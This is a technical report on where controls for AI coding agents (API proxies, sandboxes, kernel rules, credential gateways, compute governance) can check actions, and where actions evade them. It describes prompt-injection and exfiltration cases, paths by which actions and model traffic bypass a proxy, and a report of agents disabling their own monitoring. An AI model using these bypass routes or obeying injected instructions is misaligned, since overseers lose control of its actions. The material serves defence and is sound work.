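guardscope puts "model-only proxies", which relay model traffic but not tool traffic, in the same category as harnesses with no control at all. That seems wrong at first, because an API proxy can remove a tool call before the harness receives it. LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail*, for instance, lets an operator allow or deny tool calls in the model's responses by name. A company that uses it to deny a deployment tool clearly has more protection than one with no control.

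The category makes sense because guardscope measures whether an executed action crossed a checkpoint between the harness and the action's effect. An API proxy acts before that stage, when the model proposes the action. If the proxy removes the proposal, no action takes place and guardscope has nothing to classify. Once the proxy lets a proposal through, it plays no part in the execution.

The experiment couldn't have measured an API proxy because no model took part, so there was no model traffic to inspect. Toyoda and colleagues classified model-only proxies from documentation alone. The result is therefore evidence only that such proxies don't check execution, not that they are useless.

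An API proxy can come close to checking every action a model proposes, because every tool call from the model has to cross the proxy if the harness sends all its model traffic through it. The proxy can therefore enforce rules about what the model requests more reliably than rules about the effects of those requests.

Approving a proposal also doesn't determine what the harness executes. For example, `make build` runs whatever the project's build file contains at that moment, and another program may have changed the file since the agent read it.

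### Which paths begin with a visible proposal

guardscope does not sort its paths by whether an API proxy receives a proposal first, but its definitions are detailed enough to work this out. The result here is an inference from those definitions, and nobody has measured it. It assumes that the harness runs on the operator's machine and uses its own tools, and that its model traffic goes through the proxy.

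| What the proxy usually receives beforehand | Paths |
|---|---|
| A tool call that describes the action | In-memory tool, direct operation, and tool calls over HTTP, pipes or a local socket |
| Ordinary text that describes the action | Output without a tool call |
| A request that starts the action, but not all of what follows | Subprocess, background process, tool within a tool, sub-agent, scheduled job |
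| Sometimes a description, sometimes nothing | Direct connection, local intermediary |
| Often nothing | Other protocol request, request from a tool server |

The type of connection to a tool server makes no difference to an API proxy, because the model's proposed call looks much the same whether the harness later uses HTTP or a pipe. The proxy receives all of these proposals, while an HTTP tool gateway would miss calls made over pipes and local sockets.

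A model can propose an action in the text of its reply, without a tool call. The coding tool Aider, for example, parses the reply and acts on what it finds. A proxy that inspects only the structured tool-call field would miss these proposals, just as it would miss the XML calls for which AgentWarden needed a separate parser. To check them, the proxy has to interpret the text the same way the harness does.

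The proxy normally receives the command that starts a subprocess or background process, or submits a scheduled job, and can refuse it, but it receives no request for anything the program does later. Nested calls have the same problem, since the model requests the outer tool and that tool's code makes the inner call. The proxy receives the request that creates a sub-agent, but receives the sub-agent's own proposals only if that agent's model traffic also passes through it.

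Direct connections vary the most in how much information about them reaches the proxy. If the model issues a download command that contains an address, the proxy receives the address before the connection is made, but when the test suite in the failing-build example uploads its report, the proxy has received only the command that started the tests. Contact with a local intermediary is similar, and even if the proxy receives the request to the intermediary, that request may not show where the data goes next.

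The remaining two paths may begin without the model. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as functions for the model to execute, prompts as templates for users, and resources as data for the user or the model. A user could therefore attach a document from a tool server without the model proposing it. The document's text would probably cross the API boundary in the next request, so the proxy could still stop it from reaching the provider. A tool server may also request a model response through the harness. That request crosses the API boundary too, but the proxy might not be able to detect that it originated with a tool server.

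This changes the significance of the five paths that escape every placement below the kernel. For direct operations, background processes and scheduled jobs, an API proxy will usually receive at least the request that starts the action. For example, it could refuse a command that installs a scheduled job. A tool gateway would never receive that command if the harness runs it itself. The proxy can also see some requests to local intermediaries. This is an advantage for an operator that cannot install a kernel control.

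Harnesses also act without a request from the model, even on the paths in the first row. Toyoda and colleagues had to discard a trial run of each design partly because the harness wrote files when it first started. Claude Code can run hooks, which are commands the developer sets to run at particular points in a session. Anthropic says hooks, local tool servers and several kinds of helper command run with the developer's full access. If a hook reformats a file after every edit, the proxy may receive the proposed edit but no proposal for the reformatting.

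### Measuring coverage in one deployment

The number of paths a control checks is a poor guide to how much of an agent's activity it covers, because agents use some paths far more than others. If a customer-service agent has no shell and does all its work through three HTTP tools, a gateway that checks only one of the 15 paths might check every action the agent takes. The same gateway would miss nearly everything done by a coding agent that mostly edits files and runs commands. The count also doesn't reflect severity, since one missed upload can do more harm than a thousand missed file reads.

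An operator can measure its own coverage by adapting Toyoda and colleagues' method. It would list the paths in its deployment, run a harmless, recognisable action on each, and compare the control's log with an independent record from the machine. For an API proxy, the test should include a model or a simulated provider so that proposals cross the boundary. The operator should record separately whether the proxy received a proposal describing the action and whether any control checked the action when it ran.

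Ordinary use can supply a second measure. Suppose the machines that run a company's agents make 500 connections to unfamiliar addresses in a week, and the proxy's log contains an earlier tool call naming the address for 120 of them. The proxy then had advance notice of the destination in 24 per cent of cases:

```
proposal coverage = connections named in an earlier tool call / all such connections
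                  = 120 / 500
                  = 24%
```

The upload in the failing-build example would be among the other 380. Some of those would have nothing to do with an agent, because kernel records include unrelated processes. The records also do not identify the tool call behind an operation, so the operator would have to match records by time, process and destination, and investigate the connections that remain unexplained. Running agents under separate accounts or on separate machines would make the matching much easier.

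## Controls on the host, the credentials and the receiving service

Other controls can block some of the actions that an API proxy misses, such as the upload in the failing-build example. They work closer to where the action takes effect: on the host (the machine where the agent works), at the point where a program needs a credential, or at the service that receives the request. They can work even if the action doesn't appear in the model's output beforehand, but most receive little information about why the agent is taking it.

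| Control | What it can observe | What it can stop | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files and connections that the programs inside it use | Access beyond fixed limits | Whoever manages the host |
| Egress filter | Destinations of outgoing connections | Connections to unapproved addresses | Host or network administrator |
| Kernel rules | Processes, files and connections, and their order | Operations that break a rule | Administrator with full rights on the host |
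| Credentials held elsewhere | Calls that need those credentials | The same calls | The operator |
| Receiving service | Requests it receives, and the account behind each | Changes to its own data and systems | The service's owner |
| Agent identifier | Which agent sent a request | Nothing by itself | Operators and services together |

### Sandboxes and egress filtering

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features, so its limits also apply to any program that a command starts, according to Anthropic. Commands can write only inside the project folder and have no network access by default. A proxy outside the sandbox handles approved connections and checks their domains.

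Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company added these limits. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each risky step, but users approved about 93 per cent of the requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84 per cent, because commands within the limits need no approval.

Harmful instructions can also come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it.

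In the failing-build example, a sandbox without network access stops the upload even if nobody knows that the test data contains a customer record. But if the company has approved the reporting service's domain because developers rely on its reports, the record gets through. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, the network filter restricts which domains can be reached but does not otherwise inspect the traffic.

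Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to reach Anthropic's own API. An outside security researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The egress filter allowed the upload because the API was on its list of approved destinations. Anthropic now regards approving a domain as granting access to every function available there. It closed this gap in the egress filtering with a proxy that inspects requests to its API and accepts only those that carry the session's own token.

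All outgoing traffic also has to pass through the egress filter. The CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, published a design in which firewall rules drop all outgoing traffic except what passes through one proxy, which logs every request. The sandbox has to cover the whole agent too. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, so Anthropic considers it insufficient by itself for unattended work and suggests also running the agent inside a container or virtual machine.

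### How ActPlane turns rules into kernel checks

A sandbox's limits usually stay the same throughout a task, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on what has already happened, such as "run the tests before committing". ActPlane can enforce such rules. Zheng and colleagues built it with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel.

Here are two rules for the failing-build project, in a simplified version of ActPlane's notation:

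```
source AGENT    = exec "claude"
source TESTDATA = file "tests/data/**"

rule fresh-tests:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "python" "check_build.py" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "The code has changed. Test it again first."

rule keep-data-here:
  block connect "*" if TESTDATA
  because "Test data must stay on this machine."
```

The first rule allows a commit only if `check_build.py` has succeeded since the last change to the code. The second forbids network connections by any program that has read the test data. ActPlane enforces them in five steps:

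1. A compiler converts the rules into compact tables. The names and explanations stay outside the kernel.
2. A privileged process loads the tables into the kernel before the agent starts.
3. The kernel engine labels every process or file that matches a source. Each label is one bit in a 64-bit number.
4. The engine copies labels onwards when a process starts another process, or reads or writes a file.
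5. At each monitored operation, the engine compares the labels and the recorded history with the rules. It can refuse the operation, kill the process afterwards, or let it continue and send the agent advice.

Copying a label takes a single "or" operation on two numbers. If `AGENT` is the first bit and `TESTDATA` the second, the test suite's labels change like this:

```
started by the agent:       01
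reads tests/data/:          01 OR 10 = 11
tries to open a connection: second bit set, so refuse
```

The second rule therefore stops the upload without inspecting its contents, but only if somebody has already marked the test data as sensitive. In the example, nobody knows that the data contains a customer record. The rule also blocks harmless connections, such as package downloads, once the test suite has read the data, because labels normally stay in place for the rest of the session.

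The agent can add rules for itself during a task but cannot weaken those loaded before it started. Operators should likewise keep any control out of the agent's reach, because an agent may weaken it during ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring in this way.

A coding agent translated all 607 rules about system events from the study of instruction files into this notation for about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt to compile. But a rule that compiles can still be too narrow or too broad, and such rules caused most of ActPlane's mistakes in testing.

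### What ActPlane caught

Zheng and colleagues tested a judging model, ActPlane and three other methods on 114 agent sessions that broke a rule and 76 that complied. They counted a violation as resolved if the agent returned to compliance after the control intervened.

| Method | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant sessions wrongly disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
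| Fixed patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three methods that check tool calls. Most of this advantage came from violations inside scripts and other files, which those methods rarely caught. ActPlane also resolved 3.2 times as many violations as a version of itself that gives no explanations, but that comparison is less relevant to an API proxy.

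ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations whether or not it explained its refusals, but agents that received only a generic refusal seldom complied afterwards. The scoring probably understates what an unexplained block achieves, because a refused commit can count as a failure if the agent never corrects its course.

ActPlane also disturbed 18 of the 76 compliant sessions (24 per cent), almost always because a rule was too broad. When Zheng and colleagues had the rules revised using evidence from the 28 missed violations, ActPlane resolved 26 of them. This shows that the rules are easy to repair after a known failure, but it does not show how well the repaired rules would handle new cases.

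A second test used 361 workplace tasks that required something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. A model read each task description and wrote rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe action in 78 of these (74 per cent), but it also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe without it. The 28 cases it missed involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside other services, such as a database.

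These results may not carry over to accidents. The task descriptions often named the dangerous file or action, so the model had something to write a rule about. A request such as "The build fails. Repair it." mentions neither customer data nor uploads, so a model given only that request would probably not write a rule about either.

ActPlane caused little slowdown. With 32 rules loaded, it slowed a replay of agent tool calls by 1.9 per cent and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5 per cent. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4 per cent. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a block.

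### Linking model traffic to system events

Two research systems link kernel records to the model responses behind them, so an operator doesn't have to match the two by hand. Both only record events, so they can't stop anything.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a monitor that collects both kinds of evidence on the host. It attaches probes to the encryption library that the harness uses, which lets it read model traffic as plain text without a proxy. Other probes record processes, files and connections. AgentSight then uses three clues to link a model response to later events:

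- **Ancestry:** the agent, or a program it started, caused the event.
- **Timing:** the event followed the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a command, filename or address from the response appears in the event.

In the failing-build example, the response contains `python check_build.py`, and a process with those arguments starts immediately afterwards. The test suite descends from that process, so AgentSight can trace the connection to the reporting service back to the response, even though no message mentioned the service. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second model identified the attack from those. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9 per cent.

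These clues are much weaker when the effect comes later. If `check_build.py` had created a nightly job, the system's scheduler would start it hours afterwards, and the agent would not be among the job's ancestor processes. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each exchange with the model its own label. As in ActPlane, the label passes to the processes, files and connections that the exchange affects. It stays with a file after the agent has exited, and a program that later opens the file inherits it.

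Bao and colleagues tested this on two attacks. In the first, an agent created a scheduled script that later opened a network connection, and AgentLoupe traced the connection to the conversation that produced the script. In the second, one session wrote a malicious instruction into an `AGENTS.md` file and a later session obeyed it, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both links because it relies on ancestry and timing.

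Two successful cases don't show how often AgentLoupe's links are right, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how many it gets wrong or misses. If labels spread too easily, many of the files on a machine may be linked to one old conversation. AgentLoupe reduces this risk by starting a new label with each independent prompt. It slowed three tasks by 4.5 to 8 per cent.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower system, unrelated to Sidik and Rokach's AgentWarden. It tracks processes and files but does not read model traffic, so an operator would still need the API proxy's log to find out what the model had requested. The system slowed the tested workloads by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent.

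### Credentials the agent never holds

Many operators copy credentials into each agent's configuration file, and anyone who obtains the file can use them. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source alternative from the company Tuskira. The agent holds only a key to the gateway. When it requests a tool, the gateway checks whether the agent's profile permits that tool, fetches the real credential, such as a GitHub token, from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing request.

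Such a gateway can restrict even programs that never contact it. If a script on the agent's machine connects to GitHub directly, GitHub will refuse any action that needs a token, as long as no copy of the token remains on the machine.

Operators can also limit what a credential allows. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design's gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the receiving tool allows only actions that both are permitted to take. An employee therefore can't use a powerful agent to exceed their own permissions. Claude Cowork's sessions likewise get their own limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's.

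None of this would prevent the upload in the failing-build example. The customer record is already in the project, so the test suite needs no credential to read it. If the reporting service requires a key and the company knows about the reporting feature, the company could make the upload fail by keeping that key off developers' machines.

Default settings also need attention. In Tuskira's gateway, a key that isn't tied to a profile lets the caller choose any profile, so leaking that key could give access to every tool. The demonstration version also stores the text of model requests and responses unless the operator turns this off.

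### Checks at the receiving service

In Narasimha's design, a gateway and a receiving service divide the work. In Kubernetes, changes to the running software go through a program called the API server. The server can require each change to satisfy a set of rules, called an admission policy.

| | Tool gateway | API server |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | The agent, the user, the tool, its arguments and details of the session | The account, the operation and the proposed new state |
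| What it can do | Refuse the call, or hold it for a person to approve | Refuse the change |
| Whether an agent can go around it | Yes, if it has a valid token and a route to the server | No |

Suppose an attacker uses a log message to instruct any agent that reads it to reduce the number of running copies of an online shop's checkout service to zero. If the agent obeys, the gateway refuses the call because its rules forbid a value of zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, or the agent has obtained a token and contacts the API server directly, the admission policy rejects the same change. Narasimha puts the rule in both places because the gateway has more context but only the server receives every request.

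The admission policy still depends on knowing which requests come from agents. Narasimha's sample policy applies only to accounts in a group called `agents`. But in the full design, agents act through tool servers with their own accounts, so the operator must extend the policy to those accounts. If an agent used a developer's personal account, the server would treat its requests as the developer's. Narasimha reports no measurements, so it is unclear how well the design works in practice.

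A receiving service can enforce some rules that an API proxy can only approximate. For example, the service that hosts a project's code can refuse every push to the main branch, even one hidden inside `release.sh`. In the failing-build example, though, the receiving service belongs to another company, which runs it to accept test reports and has no reason to refuse this one. The service's authorisation checks protect its own systems but don't protect data that customers send it by mistake.

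### Identifiers for outsiders

When an agent causes harm outside the operator's systems, the people affected may not be able to find out whose agent it was. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose giving each running agent a unique identifier that other parties can check. The identifier could link to certificates about the agent's properties and to the person or company responsible for the agent, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could hold that party's identity and disclose it only when necessary.

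Existing identifiers can only partly trace an agent's actions. A login token ties an action to an account, but only at one service, so it can't connect one agent's actions across several services or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. IP addresses can change, and several users may share one. The identifiers that Claude Code puts in its model requests can link sub-agents' requests, but the outside services an agent uses don't receive those identifiers.

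An agent identifier would not have stopped the test suite's upload, but it could have let the reporting service tell the company which agent was responsible. The company could then have traced the session and asked for the record's deletion. But the test suite is an ordinary program, which would not normally attach an agent's identifier. Chan and colleagues raise the same difficulty for services that deal with both agents and traditional software.

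Identifiers also need wide adoption, whereas a sandbox helps the first company that installs it. Attackers could steal identifiers or use them to pick out valuable targets. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a privacy-certification scheme for websites in which certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Set-up work and blocked tasks

Most of these controls take more work to install than an API proxy, which may need only one setting changed. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two additional packages, and Anthropic explains how to check that the sandbox is on. According to Narasimha, Google's managed Kubernetes service offers a ready-made sandbox for agents, but Amazon's has no equivalent, so Amazon's customers must install and update their own.

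Isolation can also interfere with other security tools. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams found that the software they used to monitor employees' computers could not detect what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Strict limits block legitimate work, and operators respond by adding exceptions. For example, an egress filter can stop an agent from fetching documentation or packages. The documentation for the coding agent Devin includes a sample list of approved package sites and explains how to run selected `git` commands outside the sandbox when they need credentials that the sandbox blocks. Each exception reduces coverage, so an operator measuring coverage should test with the exceptions in place.

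Even a well-placed control may lack the information to judge whether a permitted action is sensible. Narasimha gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database. Every restart is authorised, but together they make the outage worse. A limit on repeated restarts would stop the loop after a few attempts and pass the problem to a person. If the agent had read logs that pointed to the database, an API proxy might allow earlier intervention, because a judging model could compare those logs with the next restart request before the harness carried it out.

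## Models the proxy does not carry, and control through computing power

An API proxy can control only the model traffic that passes through it. If the developer in the failing-build example used a model downloaded to the same machine, the proxy would receive no requests, and its log would not show that an agent had run. An operator can close many such gaps with client settings, keys and network rules, but it cannot control outsiders who run models on their own hardware. To reach them, researchers and governments have proposed controls on computing power, applied through the chips and the cloud companies that rent them out.

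### How model traffic misses the proxy

With a local model, the harness sends its requests to a program on hardware the user controls instead of to a provider. The rest of the agent works as before, so in the failing-build example the test suite would still upload the customer record, and a sandbox could still stop it. But if the suite also printed the record to the screen, that printed copy would go only to the local model and stay inside the network.

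An operator may prefer a local model for that reason, and can still supervise it with a proxy such as AgentWarden. A local model goes unsupervised only when the harness calls it directly.

Developers can bypass the proxy more easily by using accounts with other providers. A developer might sign in to a coding agent with a personal subscription, or use a service that resells access to many models, which brings its own risks. The company's files then go to a provider that may have no contract with the company.

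Some requests also skip the proxy by design, such as Claude Code's checks on fast mode and web domains, so direct connections to Anthropic's servers in an operator's firewall logs do not necessarily mean that somebody is evading the proxy. According to Anthropic, if the network blocks these connections, fast mode may report an error while model requests through the gateway keep working.

### What makes the routing binding

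Managed settings can tie Claude Code to the proxy's address. But a Cowork session in Anthropic's desktop app counts as a direct connection to Anthropic, so a company that wants Cowork on these machines has to add Anthropic to the list of allowed providers. According to Anthropic, this also allows other sessions to connect to it directly instead of through the proxy.

Credentials matter as much as the base URL. If an administrator sets only the base URL, requests go through the proxy but still use the developer's saved Claude login. Even after the company issues its own proxy credentials, the saved login stays on the machine, where another program or an unmanaged copy of Claude Code might use it. The company's own provider key is easier to protect, because if it is stored only on the proxy, a developer who bypasses the proxy can't use the company's account.

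The remaining measure is to block direct connections to providers from everywhere except the proxy. An egress filter does this better than a list of forbidden providers, which would miss any provider the administrator has not heard of.

| Route around the proxy | Managed client settings | Key held only by the proxy | Direct connections blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code pointed at another address | Stops it | Protects the company's account | Stops it |
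| Another harness using the company's account | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Another harness using a personal account | No effect | No effect | Stops it |
| A local model on a work machine | No effect | No effect | May stop the download, but not the use |
| A personal laptop on a home network | No effect | Protects the company's account | No effect |

Each measure leaves a gap that another covers, except in the last two rows. For a local model on a work machine, the operator needs to control which programs run there. For a personal laptop, the operator has to keep the company's files and credentials off the device.

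An operator can check part of this by comparing the provider's bill with the proxy's log. Suppose the provider bills the company for 10 billion tokens in a month and the proxy recorded 9.4 billion:

```
share outside the proxy = (10.0 − 9.4) / 10.0 = 6%
```

If only the proxy is supposed to hold the key, a difference that large suggests another copy of the key exists. The comparison cannot detect the use of personal accounts or local models.

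### How much AI use is unsanctioned

Surveys suggest that unapproved AI use at work is common, but estimates vary. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* cites a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations in 12 countries, which found that up to a third use AI without oversight from their IT department. Williams (2026), in *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, reports 49 per cent in a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by BlackFog, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem. In WICPA's *Survey* (2025), 59 per cent of more than 1,000 US employees used unapproved tools, as did 93 per cent of executives and senior managers.

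Fortune (2025) reported that an MIT study also found this pattern. Only 40 per cent of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while employees at over 90 per cent of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. The second figure is the share of companies where employees did this, not the share of employees.

None of these figures measures agent use. Somebody who pastes a paragraph into a free chatbot counts the same as somebody who lets a coding agent run commands all day, and the second is probably much rarer. The surveys are better evidence that sensitive data leaves through unapproved tools. The Journal of Accountancy reports a survey in which three quarters of people using such tools admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with them. About half of employees said their employer provided approved tools, but only 33 per cent said those tools fully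 met their needs. Better approved tools might therefore bring more traffic back to the proxy than another prohibition would.

### How capable downloadable models are

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produces. In 2023 such models were far behind closed ones. On a scale where the best model of the time scored 100, SemiAnalysis gave Llama 2, an open model, a score of 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model, a score of 75.7.

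Open-weight models are now a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

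In cybersecurity, open models trailed further in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for the research group Epoch AI and found that the best open one, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the closed leaders had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 160 for GLM-5.3 and 171 for the leaders, and note that some scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports a gap of four to seven months for an earlier pair of open models, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

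Even a model that is half a year behind can do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A model's refusals are no substitute for a proxy. The safety organisation SaferAI found that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The developer of a downloaded model also cannot ban an account or watch for misuse, because there is no account and the developer receives no traffic.

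Benchmarks may somewhat overstate the abilities of open models. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, the closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Many users who want a capable agent therefore still have a reason to use a provider, which creates traffic that somebody can supervise.

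### The memory needed to run one

The main hardware requirement for running a model is enough memory to hold its parameters:

```
memory for parameters (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per parameter / 8
```

Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter, but users can compress a model to about 4 bits, typically with some loss of quality. Qwen3 32B has about 33 billion parameters, which take 66 GB at 16 bits and 16.5 GB at 4 bits.

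The computer also stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation. For Qwen3 32B, these take about 0.26 MB per token at 16 bits, so a coding session of 32,000 tokens needs another 8.4 GB. This brings the total to about 25 GB, which fits within the 32 GB on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
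|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 billion | 11 GB | An ordinary gaming card with 16 GB |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 billion | 16.5 GB | One RTX 5090, with room for a long session |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

The smaller models in the table date from 2025 and are well behind today's best. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Anyone with such a card can run an agent that no provider or proxy supervises. Most individuals can't run the largest open models, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could. Three servers could hold even Kimi K3, which Raschka's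 *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes as by far the biggest open-weight model at its release.

### Customer checks and reporting by cloud companies

Every model needs chips, even one that no proxy carries. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes computing power a good point of control. Large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell to a buyer, regulators can count chips, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy. Their proposals included reporting by cloud companies, a registry of chips, and limits built into the hardware.

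Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave cloud companies a role a little like that of banks, which must know their customers and report suspicious transactions. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. From this it can estimate the size of a computation. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, and each performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

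```
1,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 10^24 operations
```

That is about 1 per cent of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report a training run. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Other laws still use compute thresholds, and these laws apply to developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a California law in force since January 2026 covers models trained with more than 10^26.

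A cloud company's records contain no prompts or tool calls. An agent that fixes a software build and one that attacks a hospital can use the same number of chip-hours. The customer may declare a purpose, but the cloud company usually can't check it without inspecting what the customer runs.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose more detailed records. AI companies would log every workload with its chip-hours, type of chip, user, model and purpose, such as research or serving customers. The log would show how much of a company's computing power goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel work, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about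 6 per cent. Even then, the log would record how many tokens a customer used but not what the model wrote.

### Location checks and limits in the hardware

Location verification is meant to detect chips that have left the country where they are supposed to be. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

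```
distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2
```

A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is normally much closer. Someone can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it appear nearer as long as the key stays inside the chip. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply may only mean that the connection is poor.

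The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. By the end of that year, Nvidia had built optional location software that it planned to offer customers. Smugglers can decline the software, so it is of little use against them, but it could help an honest company prove where its chips are.

Other designs would let a chip limit its own use. One would require a licence that expires after a set amount of computation, and the chip would slow down or stop unless the licence was renewed. Another would restrict fast connections between chips, which large training runs need far more than small ones. Both designs limit the amount of computation or communication, regardless of what the chip is computing.

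Attestation comes closest to supervising an agent. A chip or server signs a statement that identifies it and the software it has loaded, and an outsider checks the signature. Nvidia's recent data centre chips can already do this, as part of a feature that hides a customer's data from the cloud company. The statement doesn't reveal prompts or tool calls, but a regulator or cloud company could, in principle, require proof that a model server runs behind an approved proxy, which would inspect them.

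| Control | What it observes | What it does not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and reporting | Customer, number of chips, duration | Prompts, tool calls, actual purpose |
| Location verification | Which chip, and roughly where | User, prompts, tool calls, purpose |
| Licences and connection limits | Amount of computation, or links between chips | What the computation is for |
| Attestation | Which chip, and which software it loaded | Prompts and tool calls, unless that software records them |

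None of these controls would detect the upload in the failing-build example, because the test suite runs on an ordinary processor and the model's part in the task looks like any other use of a coding agent.

### Whether compute control reaches further than a proxy

A proxy works only if the operator cooperates, but a government can regulate chip sales and cloud rentals whether or not the user does. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. American rules on cloud companies would therefore cover a large share of the world's AI chips. They could apply to a customer who rents 10,000 chips to run downloaded models, even if that customer has never installed a proxy.

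They would have much more trouble with a small user, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. At the rate used above, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, while three servers with 24 chips in total can hold Kimi K3. A threshold set at the size of the training run would be more than a thousand times too high to catch a single copy of the finished model, and lowering it to 24 chips would also catch many universities and ordinary businesses.

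Scale still matters, because a few servers can run only a limited number of agents at a time, and a group that wants to run tens of thousands needs a large cluster or a provider. Controls on training could also prevent someone from creating a dangerous open model. But neither constraint helps with weights that are already public, and the Firefox attacks cost too little to need a large cluster.

Efficiency gains are a problem even for controls on training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations and so would fall below the Californian threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Such agreements assume that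 a developer needs a monitored cluster to use new algorithms. If frontier models need less computing power than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

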